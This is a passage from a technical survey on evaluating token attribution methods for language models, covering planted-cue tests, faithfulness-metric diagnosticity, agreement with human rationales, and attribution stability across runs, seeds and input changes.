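Leave-one-out did best overall, as expected, since the task was built so that removing the decisive example would make the rule ambiguous. Gradient size came second and often beat integrated gradients. But for Gemma-2-2B with ten examples, leave-one-out ranked the decisive example first in only 50% to 56% of cases on four of the five tasks, even though Ye and colleagues had fine-tuned the models and counted only questions the models answered correctly.

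To find out why, they removed the decisive example. On one task, Gemma then answered 98% of the questions correctly when the first rule was the right one and 2% when the second was, so it evidently followed the first rule by default. Each rule was correct for half the questions, so the model did not need the decisive example for about half of them. Leave-one-out ranked that example first in 50% of cases, roughly what one would expect from a perfectly faithful method.

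Two other tasks fit this explanation, but one task does not. On that task, the model was right 68.5% of the time under one rule and 31.5% under the other, so its default was much weaker. Leave-one-out still ranked the decisive example first in only 51% of cases, compared with 92% on another task with a similar split. Some of the failures may therefore be genuine failures of leave-one-out.

Bastings and colleagues' accuracy checks would detect a default rule, because a second model trained without the shortcut would do better than chance. Ye and colleagues could make their test stricter by scoring only the questions that the model gets wrong without the decisive example.

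### From planted cues to natural text

Even when a model uses the cue as intended, an attribution method that finds the cue may still fail on ordinary predictions. A planted token occurs only where it was inserted and completely determines the label. In ordinary text, the evidence is usually spread over many words, each of which changes the probability a little, and the effect of one word may depend on the others. A method could find "zib" every time and still misjudge how much "slow", "but" and "moving" each contribute to a prediction. Precision also measures only whether the right tokens rank highest, not whether their scores are the right size.

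Results already vary with much smaller changes than this. The methods ranked differently on the LSTM and BERT, even with the same data and the same rule. Ye and colleagues found that as models grew larger, gradient-based methods tended to get worse, while asking the model to name the decisive example worked better. With more examples in the prompt, the gradient-based methods held up, but the models' own answers got worse.

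Planted tests are most convincing when the cue resembles what the user is looking for. If a developer suspects that a BERT classifier relies on a few odd tokens, the results above are a good reason to use the length of the gradient. They are much weaker evidence about which method would best explain a long answer from a chat model.

### Testing the faithfulness measures

The same approach can evaluate the measures instead of the attributions. If one explanation is known to be more faithful than another, a good measure should give it the better score. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call the probability that it does so the measure's diagnosticity:

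D(F) = P( F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v )

The diagnosticity estimates use 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination of three datasets and two models. In each pair, one explanation came from LIME, leave-one-out, gradients or integrated gradients, and the other consisted of random scores. The table gives the average diagnosticity and the number of extra model runs per explanation.

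| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Correlation of scores with single-token removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Label change after removing the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

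Monotonicity adds tokens from least to most important and checks whether the probability rises along with the scores. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best on average and take little compute. But comprehensiveness did not rank a real attribution above random scores in about one pair in four. One comparison on one text is therefore weak evidence, though averaging over many texts would help.

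The score in the last row is much lower than guessing would give, mainly because ties count as failures. Removing one token rarely changes the label, so for most pairs both explanations score zero and the measure does not rank either above the other.

A larger problem is that nobody has checked whether the explanations assumed to be faithful really are. Chan and colleagues argue that these explanations are very likely to be better than random scores because they are computed from the model. They also prove that the estimate is off by less than ε if the chance of a wrongly ordered pair is below ε, but they do not measure that chance. They used six versions of the attribution methods, and if one were no better than random, even a perfect measure would reach only about 92%. The test may also favour comprehensiveness, because leave-one-out, one of the six, scores words by the same kind of deletion.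 As a remedy, they suggest using a simple model, such as a linear regression, whose correct attribution can be read from its weights.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, get closer to a known answer by editing facts stored in a model. They tested measures for written explanations, not token attributions. In one example, they edit one copy of the model so that Rihanna is a researcher and another so that she is a lawyer. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A measure applied to the first copy should score it higher than "She is a lawyer".

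The study applied seven measures to two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on four tasks. Guessing would score 0.50, and no measure beat that on every task with both models. The most reliable measure tests whether the answer stays the same when the model's reasoning is reworded. It was significantly better than guessing in five of the eight combinations of model and task, with scores between 0.51 and 0.61. Another measure, which replaces the reasoning with dots and measures the effect on the answer, scored 0.82 for Qwen on fact-checking but 0.28 for Gemma. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, no measure was significantly better than guessing.

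Ties had a large effect here too. Diagnosticity for Qwen on fact-checking was 0.03 when Zaman and Srivastava scored the effect of cutting the reasoning short as yes or no, and 0.75 when they used the change in probability.

Only one of the seven measures, CC-SHAP, uses token attributions. It compares the tokens that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation, and treats similar attributions as a sign of faithfulness. On a task about capitals and cities, it scored 0.94 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen when the explanation came before the answer. But the edits were unreliable on this task, since the edited model gave the higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation in fewer than half of the pairs. The study's highest score therefore comes from the task where it is least certain which explanation is faithful.

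Planted shortcuts would allow a similar test for token attributions. One classifier could learn to label any review containing "zib" as negative, and another any review containing "zob". Accuracy tests could confirm that each had learned its rule. Given a review containing both words, both classifiers would predict negative, but the first would rely on "zib" and the second on "zob". A good faithfulness measure should therefore score an attribution that ranks "zib" first above one that ranks "zob" first for the first classifier, and the reverse for the second.

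## Agreement with human importance judgments

Nobody knows in advance which words a model relies on in ordinary text, but researchers can measure human alignment by comparing an attribution with the words that people mark as important. Unlike a removal test, this comparison requires no further runs of the model and creates no broken sentences. The result depends on the annotators, the rule for combining their answers, and the method for scoring the overlap.

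### Collecting and merging human rationales

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers also highlighted the words that could justify the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, while posts across the whole dataset average 23 tokens. The workers who highlighted a post were not always the ones who had labelled it.

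Other datasets use different instructions. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) used two sets of markings for film reviews from SST-2. In one, about eight crowdworkers per review chose a label and then marked the words that supported their choice. In the other, two native speakers with linguistic training were told the correct label and marked the words that supported it.

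Suppose three annotators mark the words that show "The plot drags but the acting is superb" is positive. Anna marks "superb", Ben marks "acting" and "superb", and Carla marks "but the acting is superb". A majority vote keeps "acting" and "superb". The union keeps every word that anyone marked, which here means all five of Carla's. Averaging gives "superb" a weight of 1, "acting" 0.67 and Carla's other three words 0.33. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual majority vote hides real differences in how people read a text, especially on subjective questions such as what counts as hateful.

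### Scoring the overlap

Now suppose that an attribution ranks "superb" first, "but" second and "acting" third, and that k = 2. Its rationale is "superb" and "but". Precision is the share of these words that people marked, and recall is the share of the human-marked words that the rationale includes. Token F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words in both rationales by the number in at least one of them.

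| Human rationale | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: acting, superb | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| Union: but, the, acting, is, superb | 2/2 | 2/5 | 0.57 | 2/5 |

For a single text, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank rationales in the same order. The rankings can differ when a threshold is applied. IOU-F1, a common variant, counts an overlap only if its IoU reaches a threshold such as 0.5, so both rows would count as complete misses.

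This threshold can produce odd results. Muscato and colleagues trained BERT classifiers to direct their attention to particular words. On HateXplain, a model trained on randomly sampled words had a higher IOU-F1 (0.557) than one trained on the majority highlights (0.539). But the random-word model had a lower area under the precision–recall curve, which uses the whole ranking (0.681 versus 0.753).

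Ranking measures don't require a choice of k. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each human-marked word. For the majority rationale, "superb" ranks first, with a precision of 1, and "acting" ranks third, with a precision of 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Here the marked word ranks higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.92. The same attribution scores 0.33, 0.50, 0.83 or 0.92 against the same human rationale, depending on the measure.

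Chance also contributes to these scores. If people mark five words out of eight, choosing five at random gives an average F1 of 0.63. Brandl and Eberle use Cohen's kappa for this reason:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is 0.33 for both the majority and the union. The union's higher F1 comes entirely from its larger number of marked words.

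### How much annotators agree

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for any number of annotators:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Anna and Ben disagree about one of the eight words, "acting". Given how few words they mark, we would expect 2.6 disagreements by chance, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.6 = 0.62.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports alpha for three datasets that attribution studies often use. CoLA contains grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and its rationales mark the words that make a sentence ungrammatical.

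| Dataset | Alpha | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 0.84 | Two people checking rationales written by a language model |
| CoLA, grammar | 0.64 | Two people checking rationales written by a language model |
| HateXplain, hate speech | 0.46 | Published figure for three annotators |

The agreement figures for SST-2 and CoLA probably overstate how similarly people highlight text. Neither dataset had word-level rationales, so Mihaila had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them, and two people verified a sample of 195 reviews and 51 sentences. Two people who start from the same draft and change little will agree mainly because of the draft. These drafts were also not very close to what people mark unaided. The prompt used for SST-2 reached an F1 of 0.69 against hand-labelled reviews.

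For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues report agreement of 0.46 on the annotation task, which was mainly labelling the posts, and give no separate figure for the highlights. Muscato and colleagues give 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. These two values are close, but in a Portuguese dataset of comments about politicians, alpha was 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights.

Agreement can be low even among carefully instructed annotators. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark evidence for or against claims about climate change, and the average pairwise kappa was only 0.36. Some claims were vague, such as one that the polar bear population had been growing, with no place or period specified.

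An attribution method can't be expected to match people better than they match each other. It is better to score the annotators' agreement with F1 too, because alpha and F1 have different scales, and an alpha of 0.46 doesn't limit F1 to 0.46. In the example, the F1 between pairs of annotators is 0.67, 0.57 and 0.33, an average of 0.52. The attribution's average F1 against the three annotators is 0.58, which looks mediocre but is higher than the annotators' average agreement with each other.

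Scores against a merged rationale can be higher than scores against a single annotator's rationale, because voting removes individual quirks. The three annotators average 0.75 when each is scored against their majority. A method that scored 0.75 would match the majority about as well as a typical annotator does, and one that scored 0.85 would not clearly be better.

### When the model predicts a different label

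Annotators usually mark the words that support the correct label, but the model may predict a different one. If a classifier labels "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as negative, a faithful attribution might rank "drags" first. It would then score badly against annotations that mark the evidence for a positive review.

Most studies leave out the model's mistakes so that the human and the attribution method explain the same label. Brandl and Eberle asked for rationales only after correct answers, and Mihaila and colleagues evaluated LIME-LLM only on correctly classified texts. This makes the comparison fair but excludes the cases that a developer most needs to understand. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, instead had each method explain the correct label even when the model had chosen another. This keeps every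 text, but some explanations then concern a decision the model did not make.

Explaining the wrong label can reverse a ranking, since words that support one label often count against the other. This may have happened in the evaluation of LIME-LLM, where ordinary LIME had a ROC-AUC of 0.255 on CoLA. Random scores would average 0.5, and reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. The test used only ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, so if LIME had always explained the label "grammatical", its ranking would be reversed for every sentence. On SST-2, where half of the reviews were positive and half negative, always explaining the same label would reverse about half of the rankings and produce a score near LIME's actual 0.510. The large improvement over LIME is therefore weak evidence for the new method. Mihaila and colleagues also call these scores "explanation fidelity",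 although the scores measure agreement with people, not faithfulness to the model.

### When people and methods choose different numbers of words

Even a perfect ranking can't reach an F1 of 1 if the method returns more or fewer words than the person marked. If a person marks one word and the method must return five, the best possible precision is 1/5 and the best F1 is 0.33. The number of words returned, k, is usually set to the average length of a dataset's human rationales, which is too high for some texts and too low for others.

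A poor choice of k can make good and bad methods look alike. Mihaila used k = 15 for CoLA, where most sentences are shorter than that, so the rationale would often be the whole sentence. All twelve established methods had an F1 between 0.323 and 0.356, while random selection had 0.387. Some of the gradient-based methods scored above 0.7 on ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on k, so they evidently found many of the words that people had marked despite their low F1 scores.

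Setting k for each text to the number of words that people marked in it solves this problem, but it gives the method information that it would not have in normal use. When Fayyaz and colleagues did this instead of using a fixed percentage, the F1 of input×gradient for Llama-3 on one dataset rose from 29.8 to 39.5, although the attribution scores did not change.

### Alignment and faithfulness in the same models

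Fayyaz and colleagues compared attributions with rationales that the models wrote when prompted. They tested five older models: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The texts came from e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and from MedicalBios, where the task is to identify a person's medical occupation from a short biography. The table gives F1 from 0 to 100 for the three open models, with as many words selected as in each human rationale. The study's three attribution methods use attention weights or gradients, which are not available for the GPT models, so those two could only be prompted.

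| Method | Mistral, e-SNLI | Mistral, MedicalBios | Llama-2, e-SNLI | Llama-2, MedicalBios | Llama-3, e-SNLI | Llama-3, MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.0 | 41.0 | 48.7 | 35.1 | 30.6 | 24.3 |
| Gradient size | 46.1 | 38.3 | 37.3 | 41.5 | 39.8 | 36.4 |
| Input×gradient | 38.9 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 40.5 | 44.8 | 39.5 |
| Detailed prompt | 45.9 | 48.4 | 50.9 | 52.2 | 41.7 | 58.9 |
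| Short prompt | 47.0 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 50.5 | 44.7 | 58.2 |
| Random words | 27 | 22 | 27 | 22 | 27 | 22 |

The attributions scored mostly in the 30s and 40s. Prompted rationales usually scored higher, up to 59.3 for GPT-4 Turbo on MedicalBios. The prompt gave the model the correct label and asked which words supported it, which is almost the same task the annotators had. A good score therefore shows that the model can do the annotators' task, but not which words affected its own classification.

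Before fine-tuning, the open models' accuracy on e-SNLI was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and some gave every input the same label. Llama-2 still produced rationales with an F1 of 50.9.

To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the chosen words and measured how often the predicted label changed, which they called the flip rate. On e-SNLI, masking every word of both sentences changed only 2.3% of Mistral's predictions and 0.3% of Llama-2's. No rationale could look faithful here, because the models' answers hardly depended on the sentences. Masking the instructions as well raised the flip rate to as much as 100%. The problem was specific to these models on this task. Masking all the input words changed 70% of Llama-3's predictions on e-SNLI and 98% of Mistral's on MedicalBios.

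Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the three open models on each task and repeated the test. The table shows the flip rates in percent. As before, they masked as many words as the human rationale contains, except in the last row.

| Masked words | Mistral, e-SNLI | Mistral, MedicalBios | Llama-2, e-SNLI | Llama-2, MedicalBios | Llama-3, e-SNLI | Llama-3, MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
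| Attention | 48.0 | 20.4 | 61.0 | 11.5 | 48.7 | 5.4 |
| Gradient size | 52.7 | 14.2 | 54.7 | 17.7 | 55.0 | 14.3 |
| Input×gradient | 45.3 | 19.5 | 53.3 | 19.5 | 56.0 | 15.2 |
| Detailed prompt | 37.0 | 15.0 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 47.0 | 16.1 |
| Short prompt | 40.3 | 19.5 | 55.0 | 17.7 | 50.7 | 16.1 |
| Human rationale | 49.7 | 21.2 | 60.0 | 24.8 | 62.0 | 24.1 |
| Random words | 32.7 | 9.7 | 45.0 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 6.3 |
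| All input words | 66.3 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 74.1 |

The paper concludes that attributions were generally more faithful than prompted rationales. This is mostly true on e-SNLI, but there was no consistent difference on MedicalBios, where rationales from both prompts were more faithful than all three attribution methods for Llama-3. With only about 100 biographies, one changed label moves the flip rate by about one percentage point.

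The words people had chosen did better still, beating the prompted rationales in every comparison. Fayyaz and colleagues write that attributions did worse than the human words in half of the cases, but in this table they did worse in 16 of 18. The annotators had never seen the models, yet their words changed more predictions than words selected using the models' own gradients. One likely reason is that fine-tuning taught the models to use the same evidence as people. The result also suggests that these attribution methods missed many influential words.

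Fine-tuning also changed the alignment scores. On e-SNLI, the F1 of input×gradient for Llama-2 rose from 36.7 to 46.0, although the method and the human markings stayed the same. A low alignment score may therefore reflect the model more than the attribution method.

Brandl and Eberle tested four models, including the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and reached a different conclusion about faithfulness. They found that the models' own rationales were faithful, while attributions tended to emphasize structural and formatting tokens. For English film reviews, the kappa between the models' rationales and human ones was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, though in Danish and Italian it was sometimes just above 0.3. Formatting tokens can affect a model's output, so a high score for one may be correct. But annotators never saw the prompt's formatting and could not mark it, so such an attribution will look implausible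 even if it is correct.

### The dispute over plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that developers should not aim for plausibility at all. People explain things to teach, assign blame or persuade, among other reasons, but someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was right. Their example is a film review by someone who enjoyed a documentary about Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. A model might label the review negative because it associates "Iran" with negative texts. If developers had trained its highlighting component to imitate people, it would highlight "disappointed" instead. That explanation would match the human rationale and hide the prejudice, while a faithful one that highlighted "Iran" would get a lower alignment score.

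Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe how a convincing but unfaithful explanation could harm a patient. In their example, a model bases its prediction of a patient's epilepsy risk on how long ago the patient last had an appointment, but its explanation cites blood counts and hormone levels, so the doctor accepts the prediction. They also suspect that training on human feedback makes the problem worse, because it rewards answers that people find convincing.

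However, they think plausibility matters for some purposes. A student who asks why 5! is 120 needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, even if the model memorized the answer. A clinician who doubts a recommendation needs to check whether the model used medically sensible evidence. These examples support different conclusions. The student needs a good explanation of the mathematics rather than of the model, so faithfulness is irrelevant. The clinician compares the explanation with human judgment, which is useful only if the explanation is faithful. If the attribution method was designed to resemble what clinicians would say, the check will succeed whether or not the model used medically sensible evidence.

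Mihaila makes a stronger case for plausibility, calling agreement with human rationales a more principled test for high-stakes uses, mainly because faithfulness tests have serious problems such as unnatural inputs and redundant evidence. These problems are real, but human agreement still doesn't measure what the model does. Mihaila's own method, ExpNet, is a small network that takes 24 attention weights for each token from BERT's last layer and learns from human rationales to predict whether a person would mark that token. Trained on two datasets and tested on the third, it had a higher F1 than all twelve established methods each time, for example 0.473 on HateXplain against 0.396 for the next best. Attention weights therefore help to predict human highlights on a new task, but this result doesn't show that the highlighted words affected BERT's predictions. Mihaila acknowledges that the output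 reflects how annotators reason and is not ground truth.

Experiments do not show a fixed relationship between faithfulness and agreement with human judgment. The ICE study found almost no correlation between them. Sun and colleagues compared attribution types and found that explanations made of pairs of text spans agreed better with human markings than single-token attributions did, but were less comprehensive. Fayyaz and colleagues found that the words people chose were also highly influential in fine-tuned models. The relationship probably depends on whether a model has learned to use the evidence that people use, which an auditor would want to find out.

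Agreement with human judgments is more useful for evaluating a model than for evaluating an attribution method. If other tests have shown that a method is faithful for a particular model and task, low agreement is a reason to investigate the model. Without such tests, low agreement could be due to either the method or the model, and high agreement could come from a method that matches human judgments without being faithful to the model.

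### Whether highlights help people understand a model

Researchers can test usefulness directly instead of inferring it from agreement. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured whether an explanation helps predict a model's other answers. It used 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passages. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, saw the first question and the tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation and once with one. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

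| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and token together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Naming the most important token barely helped, while quoting the most important sentence helped a lot. Fluent prose added little, so an explanation can read well without being informative.

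The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, so much of its value seems to come from helping the predictor with the passage rather than informing it about Llama. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the reasoning already covers the second question, which would make the prediction much easier. In addition, the predictor was a language model, and people might benefit from different explanations.

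People can also misread an accurately displayed attribution. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 crowdworkers sentences from Wikipedia in which darker colours marked more important words. The workers rated how important one word in each of 150 sentences had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours represented random scores for 64 workers and SHAP values for the other 36.

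Ratings depended on more than a word's own colour, which was the only thing meant to affect them. They also varied with the word's length, capitalization and grammatical role, the number of sentences the worker had already rated, and the colours of neighbouring words. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important because the two words form a phrase, while an unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important by contrast. With SHAP values, neighbours affected ratings differently, so it is hard to predict how a particular display will mislead its readers.

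These biases were much weaker than the effect of colour. In the experiment with random scores, the test statistic was 581 for a word's own colour, 16 for its length and at most 1.5 for its neighbours. Most readers will therefore get the general message of a highlighted text, but they may misjudge words with similar scores. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should show importance word by word. Colouring whole phrases would prevent "New" and "York" from influencing each other, but Jacovi and colleagues did not test whether it would make readers more accurate.

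## Consistency across runs, prompts, models and methods

Removal tests and human rationales judge one attribution at a time. Consistency tests instead compare two or more attributions that ought to be similar. Studies differ in what they change between them:

| What changes | What stays the same | Possible source of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples drawn by the method | Model, input and method | Sampling error |
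| Training seed | Data, architecture, input and method | Models that learned different things |
| Wording of the input | Model and method | A fragile method, or a real change in the model's behaviour |
| Attribution method | Model and input | Different questions, or errors |
| Text to explain: the model's answer or its own written explanation | Model, input and method | An explanation that draws on other parts of the prompt |

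Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, use "consistency" differently. They train two models with different seeds and test whether the models' attributions differ most on the inputs where their attention weights differ most. A high score therefore means that the attributions agree with attention patterns.

### Measures of similarity

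Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the tokens. With dᵢ for the difference between token i's two ranks and n for the number of tokens, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that two attributions have in common. Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves:

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σᵢ aᵢ² × √Σᵢ bᵢ² )

Kamp and colleagues measured position bias with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which treats the scores as shares of a total, so no score can be negative.

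These measures can give opposite verdicts. Here are two invented attributions for "A slow but moving film":

| Word | First attribution | Rank | Second attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 5 | 0.04 | 2 |
| slow | 0.02 | 4 | 0.03 | 3 |
| but | 0.03 | 3 | 0.02 | 4 |
| moving | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| film | 0.04 | 2 | 0.01 | 5 |

The attributions look almost identical by cosine similarity (0.999) and Jensen–Shannon distance (0.12), but Spearman's correlation is 0 because the order of the four minor words is reversed. The top-1 overlap is complete and the top-2 overlap is one half. Cosine similarity is more useful here for a user who wants to know the decisive word. In a long text most tokens have scores near zero, so a rank correlation over all tokens depends mainly on words that hardly matter.

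Two sets of scores can also rank tokens identically but have a low cosine similarity. For example, (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) have a Spearman correlation of 1 but a cosine similarity of 0.38, because subtracting 2 from every score changes the vector's direction but not the order of the scores.

### Repeat runs of the same method

LIME and most Shapley estimators draw random samples, so two runs on the same model and text give different scores. The simplest Shapley estimate averages over m random orders of the tokens instead of all possible orders:

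φ̂ᵢ = (1/m) × Σⱼ [ v(tokens before i in order j, plus i) − v(tokens before i in order j) ]

In the review where either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a positive label, "superb" earns 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half. Its true value is 0.5, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.5/√m. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. Suppose that another word has a true value of 0.45 and an independent error of the same size. The last column shows how often that word would wrongly rank above "superb":

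| Sampled orders | Standard error | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 24% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 8% |

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured this instability for BERT classifiers on Yelp reviews and on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They ran KernelSHAP with five random seeds on 500 texts from each dataset. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear regression to the model's outputs on randomly masked texts.

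| Masked texts per explanation | Spearman between seeds, Yelp | Shared tokens in the top 5, Yelp | Seconds per explanation, Yelp | Spearman between seeds, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 |

With 200 masked texts, a common choice, two runs on a Yelp review shared only about one of their top five tokens. The correlations fell as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Averaging over 25 random orders gave a correlation of 0.84 on Yelp but took no less computation. Each order needs a model run for every token, so 25 orders of a 100-token review take 2,500 runs. The average explanation took 184 seconds.

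Two runs can give tokens nearly the same scores but rank them very differently. On Yelp, with 25 masked texts, the mean squared error between runs rounded to 0.00, but the rankings were almost unrelated. This matters for studies that choose a sample size based on how stable the scores are. For example, *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) chose 1,000 samples because the instability of the estimated values was then usually below 0.1.

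Yang and colleagues avoid variation between runs by training a second network to predict Shapley values directly, which is about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples. The network gives the same scores every time it runs on the same input, so any errors in its predictions also repeat.

Sampling during text generation adds another source of randomness. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, note that Shapley values' guarantees assume deterministic inference. The scores add up to the total change in output only if v(S) has one fixed value for each set S. If the model samples a new answer every time the method evaluates a set, the terms in the sum no longer cancel. Storing one answer per set and reusing it restores the sum, but the attribution then depends on one sampled answer per set.

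Sampling error also limits every other kind of measured consistency. If two runs on one model correlate at 0.37, runs on two identical models would also correlate at only 0.37. A study that uses a sampling method to compare models, prompts or explanations should therefore also report the correlation between repeat runs.

### Models retrained with different seeds

Two models with the same architecture, data and accuracy can have different attributions. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) concludes that, in such cases, researchers should describe the distribution of explanations over equivalent models instead of explaining only one trained model.

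Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 classifiers per dataset that differed only in their seeds. They kept models of equivalent accuracy and computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and involves no sampling. To measure stability, they correlated each model's attribution with the average attribution of the others.

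In the first dataset, every ten-word sentence contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. Stability was almost perfect, with high scores only for the name. The second dataset had a random word in place of "James", so only the absence of "John" marked that class. No word in those sentences should have scored high, yet stability was still around 0.7. The highest average scores went to the beginning and end of the sentence and to the words around the replacement, similar to the position biases in models trained on random labels.

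A correlation of 0.7 with the average also implies a weaker correlation between two individual models, because averaging over many models removes most of the noise. If the models share a common pattern and differ by independent noise, two of them would correlate at about 0.7² = 0.49.

Stability was also higher for classifying abstracts as astrophysics or number theory than for classifying articles as news or opinion. Loncour and colleagues suspect this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies, but the two datasets also differ in language and text length.

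Overlap between models means little without a baseline. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini et al., 2021) compares the top 25% of tokens for two classifiers trained from different random starting weights. It also compares a trained classifier with one whose classification layers are still random. The table gives shared tokens as a percentage of all tokens in either set, averaged over four datasets and four architectures.

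| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Random selections would score about 14. The overlap of 68 for gradient size is less reassuring than it looks, because an untrained classifier produces the same figure. The classifiers in each pair shared a pretrained encoder, which could explain why their gradients are similar. Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished a trained classifier from an untrained one.

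One experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) simulates retraining by adding small random numbers to DistilBERT's attention weights. Attention-based token rankings from ten such variants had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.64, and the order of "extremely" and "poor" reversed half of the time. The paper proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, and presents the experiment as an example of the same problem in a language model. However, the proof doesn't cover attention, which the paper says would need different axioms. Random noise in the weights may also affect a model differently from retraining.

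### Small changes to the input

Token rankings become less similar as more of the text changes, even when the predicted label stays the same. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports this for integrated gradients and LIME on all the models and datasets it tested. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) treats such ranking changes as evidence that the attributions are unfaithful, because the altered texts get the same predictions as the originals.

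A model can give two inputs the same label for different reasons, so a faithful attribution can change even when the label doesn't. Suppose that a classifier gives "A superb, moving film" a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and 0.93 without "moving". If "decent" replaces "superb", the probability is 0.90, but it falls to 0.55 without "moving". The label is still positive, but a faithful attribution should raise the score of "moving" from about 0.02 to 0.35.

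*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument for its own attribution method, RISE (unrelated to the image method of that name). After paraphrasing, its rankings had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the originals and a top-5 overlap of 0.86. The paper says that rankings may change when the dependencies between words change. This is reasonable, but someone could say the same of any unstable method. To support the claim, a researcher would have to show that the rankings changed most where the model's responses to removals also changed most.

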